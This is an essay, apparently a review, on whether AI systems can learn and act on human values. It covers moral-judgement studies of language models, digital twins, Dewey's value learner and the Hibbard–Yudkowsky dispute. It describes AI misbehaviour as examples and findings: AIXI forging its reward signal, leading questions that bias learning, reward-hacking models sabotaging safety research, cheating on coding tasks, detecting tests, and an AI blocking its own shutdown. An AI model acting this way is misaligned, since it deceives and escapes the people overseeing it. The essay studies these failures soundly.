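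It is less clear that MIRI ever aimed for the judgement of an ordinary person. The goal on the Arbital page is human values "in all [their] glory", a much higher standard. In the fable, the programmers are delighted because their AI "seems to be getting lots of new moral problems right", shortly before the AI destroys them. So in 2016 Yudkowsky was already treating good answers to moral problems as weak evidence of safety. One participant in the later exchange recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions.

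On balance, Barnett is right that specifying human values to an ordinary person's standard turned out to be easier than MIRI's writings suggested, though MIRI's researchers are also right that this was not their main worry. A year later, Barnett wrote that he stood by the content of his argument but had worded it carelessly. He restated it as a point about behaviour, saying that many people had expected AI systems to follow flawed goals rigidly, whereas language models mostly do what their users intend.

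### How closely do models match people's moral judgements?

One large comparison uses the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare when someone must die. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of language models with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The distance $D$ between a model's choices and people's preferences shrank with the model's size $S$:

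$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, so halving the distance requires a model roughly 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation in this distance between models. Models that reason at length before answering were even closer, especially small models.

This fits the view that better predictors learn more about human values, but progress is slow by this measure, and other measures give conflicting results. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), Kirgis gave models a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several separate concerns, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The models differed from each other and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. Abdulhai and colleagues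 (2024), cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), had found instead that larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely.

Part of the conflict may come from the questions used in the experiments. A model may be able to predict that most people care about respect for authority and still give a different answer when asked for its own view, because its developers trained it to. Neither the dilemmas nor Haidt's questionnaire measures how accurately a model can predict people's answers. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the model what people would choose and compare its predictions with their actual choices. However, a model used as Barnett proposes would be giving its own ratings, so differences between its answers and people's would matter in practice.

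*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also reports that a simple linear rule can identify the concerns in Haidt's theory from a model's internal activity, most easily in the middle layers. This makes it more plausible that prediction produces moral concepts without anyone labelling them. The same review cites a 2025 finding that people rate models' moral advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists. That result is harder to interpret, because a rating shows that people found the advice convincing, and a model trained on people's ratings has been trained partly to be convincing.

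### Predicting choices in experiments

Moral dilemmas cover only a small part of what people value, and much of the rest shows in ordinary choices. Centaur, a model described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to predict such choices in psychology experiments. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Centaur's developers further trained an existing 70-billion-parameter language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

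Critics have questioned whether Centaur works anything like a human mind. A simpler limitation for value learning is that Centaur learns to predict mistakes and sensible choices in the same way, so even a perfect version would have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### Predicting one particular person

The daughter needs to know what her own mother wants. If 70% of people in the mother's situation would rather stay at home, a model that predicts this for everyone is right 70% of the time without using any information about the individual. To study the harder task of predicting what a particular person wants, researchers use *digital twins*, which are language models that are given a lot of information about one real person and then asked to answer new questions as that person would.

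In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to build language-model twins of real people. People don't always repeat their own answers when asked again, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. On questions from a long-running American social survey, the twins scored 0.86, compared with 0.74 for a model that knew only demographic facts such as age and sex. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions about money. The scores for different tasks may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that text is a better guide to what people say than to what they do.

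*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results for "digital twins", which are language models that imitate individual people. The twins were tested on Twin-2K-500, a data set with more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people. Basic twins predicted 71.7% of new answers correctly, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

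These figures are a poor measure of how much a twin has learned about one person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared predictions based on different amounts of information. Accuracy here depends on how close the predicted answer is to the real one, so even random answers score well.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 |
| The question only | 0.734 |
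| The question and demographic facts | 0.746 |
| The question and detailed personal data | 0.748 |

A model that knew nothing about the person closed 28% of the gap between random and perfect answers. Detailed personal data raised this to 32%, and nearly all of that gain came from demographic facts. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The detailed data improved the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers, but the correlation stayed modest. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.

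*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted personality traits from people's writing. Most people are fairly close to the average, so a model can achieve low average error by guessing the average, without capturing anything about the individual. In many configurations, the predictions stayed near what the model would guess about anyone. GPT-4 gave the clearest exceptions, but only for some traits. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also examines why richer descriptions of people don't make a model's answers more faithful to the individual.

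When a language model mispredicts a person's answers, the information it needed may already be in the data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, on 600 cases from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. Given the full transcript of a person's survey, the model predicted 57.3% of answers exactly. The researchers then built a program that reads the new question, works out what the answer might depend on, and searches the person's earlier answers for relevant evidence. When the model received this evidence instead of the full transcript, its accuracy rose to 62.3%. Measured against the answers the same people gave in another wave of the survey, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. The model had failed to use information it already had, so more capable models may do considerably better.

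A superintelligence would presumably make full use of the mother's answers. Even then, her wishes may differ from the average in ways she has never put into words, and a model that falls back on the average will make its largest errors about unusual people.

### Whose values do models reflect?

Text is not a fair sample of humanity, because the people who write most of it are younger, more often online, and more likely to write in English than people in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* notes that mostly English training text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that this may persist in models trained on many languages.

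*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026) tested a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received little training beyond prediction, by asking it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control, and feminist criticism by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on gender stereotypes. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many governments had already negotiated the wording.

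The model is very old, and a current one would probably summarise the same texts far more accurately. But it was close to a pure predictor, so its output shows what prediction can produce without correction. Its training text included many Australians defending their gun laws. It may have been able to imitate them, but when nobody specified whose view to take, it tended towards the one common in its data.

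A better predictor could describe Australian, Indian and American opinion equally well, but someone would still have to decide which opinion an AI should act on. In the mother's case, a family's culture strongly affects whether moving her to a care home looks like good care or abandonment, so an average over the world's text would be a poor answer for most families.

### Pressure and irrelevant details

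A useful value function has to give the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Two studies examine ways models might fail at this. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) is about details that have no bearing on the moral question. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) is about models that give way to pressure over a moral judgement, whether the pressure favours the right or wrong answer.

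A model's ratings are useless as a safeguard if it gives way under pressure, though giving way can look like a virtue in ordinary use because people are often right when they object. Suppose a model correctly says that sedating a mother to keep her quiet would be wrong, then changes its rating when her tired daughter insists that it would be kinder. An AI trying to get a high score for a bad plan could apply the same pressure far more skilfully than the daughter.

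One participant in the Barnett exchange said he would be more optimistic if nobody could *jailbreak* language models (trick them into breaking their rules), even without separate filters on their inputs and outputs. This is a sensible standard, because engineers couldn't safely let a powerful optimiser question a model that gives good ratings only when the questioner is honest, even though such a model has learned a lot about human values.

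### Reflection and strong optimisation

A model that matched people's present judgements perfectly might still fail to predict what they would endorse on reflection. A model trained only on European writing from 1700 would probably have rated slavery as acceptable, and most of the writers it learned from would have agreed. To do better, it would have had to favour the stronger arguments of a few dissenters. Modern models may well be able to reason this way about our own mistakes, but measuring their agreement with survey answers can't show it, because a model that correctly rejected a popular opinion would score lower.

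Surveys also can't show how a value function performs when an AI searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher than any good plan. Researchers who test 1,000 ordinary plans would probably never see one. An AI that considers ten plans has about one chance in 1,000 of finding one, but an AI that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find several and choose one of them, since they score highest. In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky compared this to testing the balls in one barrel and then drawing from another. Results from tests on ordinary plans no longer apply when a more capable AI considers kinds of plans that nobody tested.

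Some people expect a learned function to fail less badly than a handwritten one. Someone who describes a face in words may forget the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs will produce faces that look nearly right. Similarly, a function learned from human writing should contain at least a rough version of everything people often care about, including the novelty and consciousness that philosophers worry about leaving out. This is a good reason to prefer learning. But the network in this example produces typical faces, and a search for the picture that a face detector scores highest may instead find one that doesn't look like a face at all.

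A second model could catch some of the first one's errors. If the first model overrated a harmful plan once in every 10,000 plans, and the second independently rejected 99% of those, one plan in a million would get past both. An AI that considered 100,000 plans would then have about a 10% chance of finding such a plan. But models that learn from much the same text probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

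## Would an AI that knew human values act on them?

A model that rates plans well is no use if the AI that chooses the plans ignores its ratings. AIXI, the ideal agent that takes whichever action promises the most reward, is the clearest example of an AI that could know human values without being motivated by them. Suppose the daughter puts AIXI in charge of her mother's care and rewards it every evening by typing a score from 0 to 10 on a keypad. AIXI would learn what pleases her, and at first it would look after the mother well, because it has no easier way to earn a 10. Then it finds a way to send the keypad's signal itself. The daughter has bad days, so her scores average 8. Over 1,000 evenings, honest care would earn 8,000 points and forged signals would earn 10,000, so AIXI would forge the signal. It could predict the daughter's horror and even what she would say, but it would use that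 prediction only to keep her away from the keypad.

### Dewey's value learner

In 2011 Daniel Dewey argued that any agent built to maximise reward has this fault, because it works for the reward and not for whatever its designers meant the reward to represent. His alternative, the *value learner*, treats what it observes as evidence about which utility function is right, like the AI that takes the word "friendly" as a clue. At each step it chooses

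$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}, a_t) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and $h$ is a complete history that might follow. Bostrom's formula has the same form, with worlds in place of histories.

*value learners and wireheading*, a post about Dewey's rule, uses the example of a drone that can take your sandwich to your workplace or to your home. Suppose that delivery to the place you want is worth 10, delivery to the other is worth nothing, and the drone considers each place equally likely to be the one you want. Guessing has an expected value of 5. If phoning you reduces the value by 1 and settles the matter, phoning has an expected value of 9, so the drone phones, even though nobody programmed it to ask questions. It also has no reason to forge your answer, provided that it doesn't count a forged answer as evidence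 of what you want.

That condition depends on $P(U \mid h)$, the rule that links evidence to values, which the designer has to supply. The philosopher Steve Petersen remarks that Dewey's approach therefore moves most of the problem back a step. Suppose the designer's rule is that people want whatever they tell their doctor they want. The mother tells her doctor that she is happy to take her tablets. The AI's world model correctly predicts that she is lying and will flush them away. Its rule still favours utility functions in which she wants the tablets, so it grinds them into her porridge. More observation wouldn't correct the AI's goal, even though its forecasts are right, because the rule determines what each observation implies about her values.

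### Choosing the evidence

A badly designed rule can also give the AI a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for delivering a package where you want it, but loses 1 point for asking you and another 4 if it has to fly to your home instead of your work. If a neutral question gets either answer half the time, its expected score is (9 + 5)/2 = 7. But if it asks, "You'd like it at work, wouldn't you?", you say yes 95% of the time out of politeness. If the rule takes your answer at face value, the expected score rises to 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 5 = 8.8, so the drone asks the leading question.

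Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when certain kinds of agent would have this problem, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. One way to rule out the leading question is to require that no action shift the agent's beliefs about values on average:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_{<t}, a)\,P(U \mid h) = P(U \mid h_{<t}) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The leading question breaks this requirement because it raises the average probability of "work" from 50% to 95%. A rule that discounted polite answers would meet the requirement. Under that rule, the drone would learn almost nothing from the leading question and would expect only about 4 from asking it. But a rule that ignored all evidence would also meet the requirement, and it would be useless.

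### Hibbard's plan

Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise happiness was an early attempt to get an AI's basic motive from data. Yudkowsky attacked it in *Magical Categories*. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) started from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He thought laws are always ambiguous, and worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Animals learn because some experiences reinforce what they do, so he proposed giving machines an emotion, love for all humans, to guide their learning.

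Engineers would train a system to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire it into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines were doing. The machines would then learn to predict people's future happiness, and perhaps their health and wealth, and use these predictions as their own values.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might do better if unhappy people died, so he modelled his machines on a mother who values each child and attends to whichever needs her most. He didn't want machines to value being with people, since they might force their company on us, but they could value our wanting to be with them. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own.

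In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky first raised the prospect of a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that no such recogniser would mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He complained that Yudkowsky had compared his idea to the army's failed tank detector, though he had never proposed that kind of network.

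He also said he had already replaced the static recogniser. In his 2004 version, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises reinforce it by agreeing with its judgements. A second set learns how to behave, and happiness, as the first set defines it, reinforces that learning.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that many researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published the remark. He argued that the problem affects supervised learning and reinforcement in general, and that one can always claim some other algorithm would avoid it without specifying how. Hibbard (2006) replied that Yudkowsky had shown only that particular systems fail. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that reinforcement learning is just a framework for separating a machine's motives from its means, as Yudkowsky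 himself had done when discussing AI goals.

### What the smiling faces were meant to show

*Magical Categories*, written two years later, contains two objections, the first of which is about what the recogniser learns. Yudkowsky imagines a training set with three smiles and eight other pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later the AI encounters a molecular smiley face. Two ways of sorting pictures fit all eleven examples, but only one of them counts the molecular face as a smile. Hibbard finds the right answer obvious because he knows what he wants the machine to do. Someone with a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

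The second objection would apply even if the machine learned exactly which expressions Hibbard calls smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 version would fail the same way, because the machine could manufacture things that resemble its programmers and have them agree that hydrogen atoms are happy.

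Hibbard was right that a good recogniser can tell a person from a picture of a face. That answers the galaxy of smiley faces as Yudkowsky first described it, but not the second objection, because the permanently smiling people would be real people. Happiness, which Hibbard had always meant, is a better target than smiles, but an AI could still raise it with drugs.

Hibbard's later work addresses this. In 2012 he published a note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, and his 2015 book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, credits Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about AI that follows its instructions too literally. (The title page lists MIRI as one of Hibbard's two affiliations.) He still thought that machines should learn human values statistically, because people can't describe them adequately with rules. But he now proposed a utility function that evaluates outcomes at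 one time from the perspective of people at another. If an AI considers drugging the mother until she is content, it scores that future low because it uses her values today rather than those she would have once drugged. This removes the gain from altering people to make them easier to please. The drawback is that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so a designer has to decide when the later person's opinion should count. The book also discusses how an AI could adapt as humanity's values evolve.

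### Knowing or caring?

Years later, participants in an online discussion disagreed about what Yudkowsky's objection was. Some said he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want and had only denied that it would care. Others pointed out that in his example the machine acquires a shallow concept of smiling faces instead of happiness, which sounds like a failure to learn. They could cite his statement that the real problem of Friendly AI (his term for AI that is safe and good for people) "is one of communication".

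Both readings fit part of the essay, because two components of Hibbard's plan could learn about happiness. Engineers train a recogniser early and make it the machine's motive, and the machine builds its own world model once it is very intelligent. Yudkowsky doubted that the recogniser would learn the right concept of happiness, though he accepted that the world model eventually would. By then the machine's motive would already be the recogniser's concept, and a better understanding of happiness would only help it pursue the wrong thing. The machine would fail to care about happiness partly because the recogniser was trained before the machine could learn the right concept.

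This makes the quality of early learning important, and here the essay is out of date. Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a network can learn a complicated concept from examples by asking why nobody simply trains one on winning and losing sequences of chess moves. Networks later came close to doing that for the game of Go. One network in DeepMind's program AlphaGo won 85% of its games against a strong conventional program without searching ahead. A participant in the discussion saw this as evidence that early systems can learn much better approximations of "good" than anyone could have known in 2008. It is some evidence, but training can correct a network's mistakes about winning because the rules of Go determine who won, and there is no equally reliable way to correct its mistakes about happiness.

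In 2013, Bensinger summarised the argument that an AI could understand human values without acting on them as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that a machine unable to tell "maximise human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would be too confused to become powerful. Bensinger replied that the machine needn't be confused. Programmers write the goal of an early "seed" AI when neither they nor the AI understand human values well, and that goal then guides how the AI improves itself. When the AI later understands what its programmers meant, it will replace its goal only if its existing goal gives it a reason to.

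He didn't expect the AI to become good by accident either. An AI with almost any goal will try to become more intelligent, because intelligence would help it reach that goal, but being good to people helps with very few goals. An AI with half-good values that edits its own morality is at least as likely to make it worse as better.

One critic objected that Bensinger assumes a hand-written utility function, so his argument doesn't apply to language models. The critic also said that "doesn't care" should be "might not care", which is a reasonable correction. Bensinger shows that understanding doesn't guarantee good motives. How often an AI that understands human values would also have good motives depends on how engineers produce those motives.

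### Petersen's argument that learning goals leads to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks knowing human values and acting on them might go together fairly often. His example is Bostrom's famous AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even that goal is hard to write down. Programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they would snap at once, and clips that nobody is left alive to use. They can't settle every such question beforehand, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

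Petersen describes an apparent obstacle to learning a final goal (one that the AI pursues for its own sake), which he calls Hume's dilemma. If the AI changes the goal because it falls short of some standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that people do refine their final goals, as Scrooge does when he comes to value company over money, by looking for *coherence*, a set of beliefs and aims that support each other and are all open to revision. Coherence can guide the choice of goals without being a goal itself. He regards Dewey's value learner as a coherence reasoner because it uses its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out.

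Petersen next considers how an agent should treat its future selves, using an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners in a shared plan.

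But software can copy, split and merge, so an AI would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant with the same goal. Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the AI's designers. If the AI directs its successors towards its own goals, it should see that its designers directed it towards theirs. It would consider why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' aims came partly from other people, and there is no sharp line between their aims and other people's either, so the AI would end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly ethical reasoning, and notes that it resembles coherent extrapolated volition.

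He gives the argument about a 30% chance of being right, because it depends on many plausible claims all being true. Six steps, each 82% likely given the ones before, would give the same figure. He also concedes that the argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to program directly. If engineers could specify a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine that maximised the number of paperclips could become superintelligent, "we would still be in serious trouble". He accepts, too, that coherence alone isn't enough for ethics, since a ruler could consistently want nothing except suffering.

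The step backwards to the designers seems weaker than Petersen allows. An AI may need its future selves to share its goal because they will carry out its plans, but it doesn't need its designers for that. It can understand exactly what they intended and treat it as a fact about its own history, as people do with what natural selection favored in their ancestors. The lack of sharp lines doesn't help the argument much either. Midnight differs from noon even though there is no exact moment when night becomes day, and an AI could likewise tell a copy that shares its goal from a woman who wants to keep her garden.

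Petersen's argument is stronger for an AI that is still unsure of its goal and treats its designers' intentions as evidence about what that goal is. Such an AI would have a reason to ask what they wanted the paperclips for. But it would be Dewey's value learner with a good rule for $P(U \mid h)$, and someone would have had to give it that rule.

### When one network holds both knowledge and motives

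In Bensinger's argument, the seed AI's goal is separate from its knowledge. A language model, by contrast, uses the same parameters to predict what a nurse would say and to give its own advice, so training that changes one may change the other. If a model's knowledge and goals are mixed together like this, training it to behave well in a few situations might make it behave well in many, because it has already learned what those situations have in common.

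Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in June 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn the descriptions into difficult conversations in twelve fields, with criteria for a good answer to each. In one conversation, a user who is about to stop taking a sedative and will be alone at home asks only for calming films. A model without training on such conversations recommended some films, while a model with that training first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged the user to see a doctor or pharmacist.  It then recommended some films too.

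The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but for one they replaced 5% of the ordinary training data with the trait conversations. That model did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had developed independently, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three tests.

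A stricter experiment used only conversations about health and then tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the ordinary one on 17 of 19 tests, by an average of 11.3 points. The scores below are from that experiment, and higher is better.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained on good conduct in health |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
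| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

The ordinary model's scores show that a single network can have a gap between what it knows and how it acts. It answered questions about alignment almost perfectly but scored very badly on a test that gave it a chance to cheat on a programming task. The tests use different scales, but the results strongly suggest that the model's behavior was worse than its answers. Training on health advice narrowed the gap considerably, though the model still scored poorly on cheating.

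A control experiment suggests that rewarding a model for acting well improved its behavior more than exposure to the situations alone. The researchers used the same trait conversations but rewarded a model only for being helpful and following instructions, not for showing the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they compared, whereas rewarding the traits produced significant improvement on seven.

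Some of the improvement could reflect caution instead of better values. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and in everyday conversation its refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It may also have learned to recognise tests. On the 16 tests that used data from real users, it did better on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Part of the effect therefore seems to carry over to ordinary use, though perhaps less than the headline figure suggests.

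### Narrow training in the other direction

Motives can shift just as widely for the worse. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models that had learned to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated ways. This result is known as *emergent misalignment*. In another 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let models learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks. At about the point in training when the models learned to do this, they also began trying to sabotage safety research.

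These models probably retained their knowledge of what good behaviour is. Tom Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses internal features connected with being a helpful assistant, and that reactivating those features can restore good behaviour. Sam Marks and colleagues suggested in 2026 that this happens because a model learns to imitate many characters, kind and cruel, as it learns to predict text, and later training selects one of them to act as the assistant. If so, the network has learned enough about human values to imitate both good and bad characters, but that knowledge doesn't determine which one it acts as.

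Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, to see how far the damage would spread. One had already been through the trait training, and the other had had no reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each model's score fell.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
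| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at medicine, as the researchers intended. The damage spread to everything else in the first model but stayed mostly within medicine in the second. The comparison doesn't show that the traits were responsible, because a long course of ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected the second model just as well.

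Instructions can also shift a model without training. When the researchers told the ordinary model to play a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's average fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to play a careful adviser improved both models by about the same amount, so the training hadn't simply made the trait-trained model ignore its instructions.

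None of these tests covers the situation that worried Yudkowsky, in which a machine is powerful enough to get what it wants without pleasing anyone. Graders with written criteria rewarded the good conduct, so the models could have learned to value whatever conduct such graders approve of. The coding result is some evidence against the simplest version of this possibility, since a model that only wanted high scores would have kept cheating, but it doesn't rule out subtler versions. Jagadeesh and colleagues also warn that methods for firmly establishing a character in a model could establish a bad one. Openness to correction was one of the weaker traits they measured in recent models.

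## What would learning from humans need in order to succeed?

Suppose engineers offer to build the daughter an AI that learns what her family wants and acts on it. The AI would have to meet six requirements, and it could still do serious harm if it met only five.

The AI's designers would have to decide whose values count and how to combine them. Suppose a mother wants to stay at home, her daughter wants to stop worrying, and her son doesn't want to pay for carers. An AI that gave each of them one vote might move the mother into a care home by two votes to one. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) suggests that a very capable AI might find agreement where people see only conflict. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice and another wants Italian because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant suits them both. Some family disagreements can be resolved this way, but others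 remain after everyone has explained their reasons.

The engineers would also have to supply assumptions for distinguishing people's aims from their errors, because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them. Without these assumptions, the AI might mistake an error for an aim and help the mother to stop taking her tablets.

The AI would have to extend a person's values to situations nobody has faced. Suppose a company starts selling a robot that imitates dead husbands. The AI orders one for a widow because everything it has seen suggests that she misses her husband, but the robot horrifies her.

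The AI's model of a person's values must stay accurate when the AI searches hard for outcomes that score well. Sarma and Hay describe a household robot that looks for nutritious meals and cooks the family pet. A robot that only chose from a recipe book would not have made this mistake, even if its idea of a good meal also failed to rule out pets.

The AI must not change the people it learns from to make them easier to please. Getting the mother to prefer television to her garden might take less effort than looking after the garden. Stuart Russell has warned that social media algorithms built to hold people's attention have a similar incentive.

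Finally, the AI must let people correct it while its understanding of their values is incomplete. If it wrongly concludes that the mother wants silence above all, it might disconnect her phone and then stop the daughter from shutting the AI down, because it couldn't keep the house quiet once it was off.

### What is the AI supposed to learn?

Engineers can't check whether an AI has learned someone's values unless they have defined "value". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers and found that most don't define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for values, which risks reducing complicated, culture-dependent ideas to choices between two options.

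Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preferences don't fully capture human values. A drug addict, for example, may want a drug but wish they didn't. In a test called "Less Is More", children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, and so get fewer treats. Anyone who inferred their preferences from this result would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

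Sotala proposes a definition of human values based on psychology and reinforcement learning. People form concepts that group situations in which they have been rewarded, and come to value those concepts for their own sake. The feelings attached to a concept may be how the brain records its value. On this account, a woman who has spent many happy afternoons in her garden comes to value "my garden" itself.

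Sotala gives more weight to what people like than to what they want, because the brain handles the two separately and wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. This would help with an addict who no longer enjoys the drug, but not with one who still does. He calls the idea a preliminary conjecture. It is also a normative assumption, because neuroscience can't establish which of the two an AI should serve.

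Sarma and Hay would give the AI a rough picture of human values to start from. They divide those values into emotions like attachment and playfulness that people share with other mammals, the effects of human thought, and several thousand years of culture. An AI that started with the mammalian part might need few examples to learn that a family loves its dog. It would still have to learn which animals the family treats as companions and which as food, and on a farm the same animal can be both.

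People also give different weights to the same values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a method that learns from demonstrations and comparisons what each value means in a given setting and how much each person cares about it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a simulated road network. Somebody has to list the relevant values beforehand. The method can then describe precisely how members of a family disagree, but it doesn't settle the disagreement for them.

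### Inferring values that nobody has shown

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that an AI could infer values it hasn't seen from ones it has. For example, most people have never had to run away from a scorpion in their bedroom, but we can safely predict that they don't want one there because they care about their health, which also affects many of their other choices. Statistics alone can predict which songs somebody will like, because millions of others have listened to them. An AI would need this kind of inference for a personal dilemma or an unprecedented disaster, where no such records exist.

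The paper gives a formula for the value $V$ that a person places on an outcome $o$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much she values the outcome for its own sake. Each impact is the difference she expects the outcome to make to $x_i$, something else she cares about.

Suppose the mother would rate a stroke at −100 and a year of dizziness at −5. She believes that her tablets cut her yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2%, which she values at +3, and that they cause all of her dizziness, which she values at −5. The tablets therefore have a total value of −2, and she stops taking them. If the AI keeps her ratings but corrects her false belief that the tablets cause her dizziness, their value becomes +3.

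This is a simple version of working out what she would want on reflection. An AI that stored only one score for "taking tablets" couldn't do it. The paper leaves open whether an AI should act on the corrected value, using the example of a smoker who wouldn't smoke if he knew the risks.

The method works best for extreme cases. Almost everything people care about depends on being alive, so an AI could easily infer that they don't want a catastrophe, even of a kind that has never happened. It is harder to infer whether the mother would want the robot husband, because it might relieve her loneliness but conflict with her loyalty to the man she married, and she has never had to weigh one against the other.

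Sotala gives the example of American property law, which used to hold that a landowner also owned the air above, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Under that rule, aeroplanes would trespass on all the private land they flew over. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suspects that the change seemed right because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. An AI that knew why people valued owning land might have predicted the decision, while one that knew only that they preferred to own everything above it would have grounded the planes. But the reasons for owning land don't determine exactly how high ownership should extend. Sometimes there is no answer for an AI to find until people decide what they value in a new situation.

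### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model of an AI and a person who share a goal that only the person knows. In the version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use in *AssistanceZero*, both players try to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\Big]$$

At every step, the person and the AI each take an action in the current situation. The reward depends on what the person wants, which the AI has to work out from what the person does. Later rewards count for less.

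In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an AI watches a person first and acts later, while in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning it does both at once. Like Dewey's value learner, the cooperative AI has a reason to ask questions when it is unsure what the person values, and it has nothing to gain from deceiving them.

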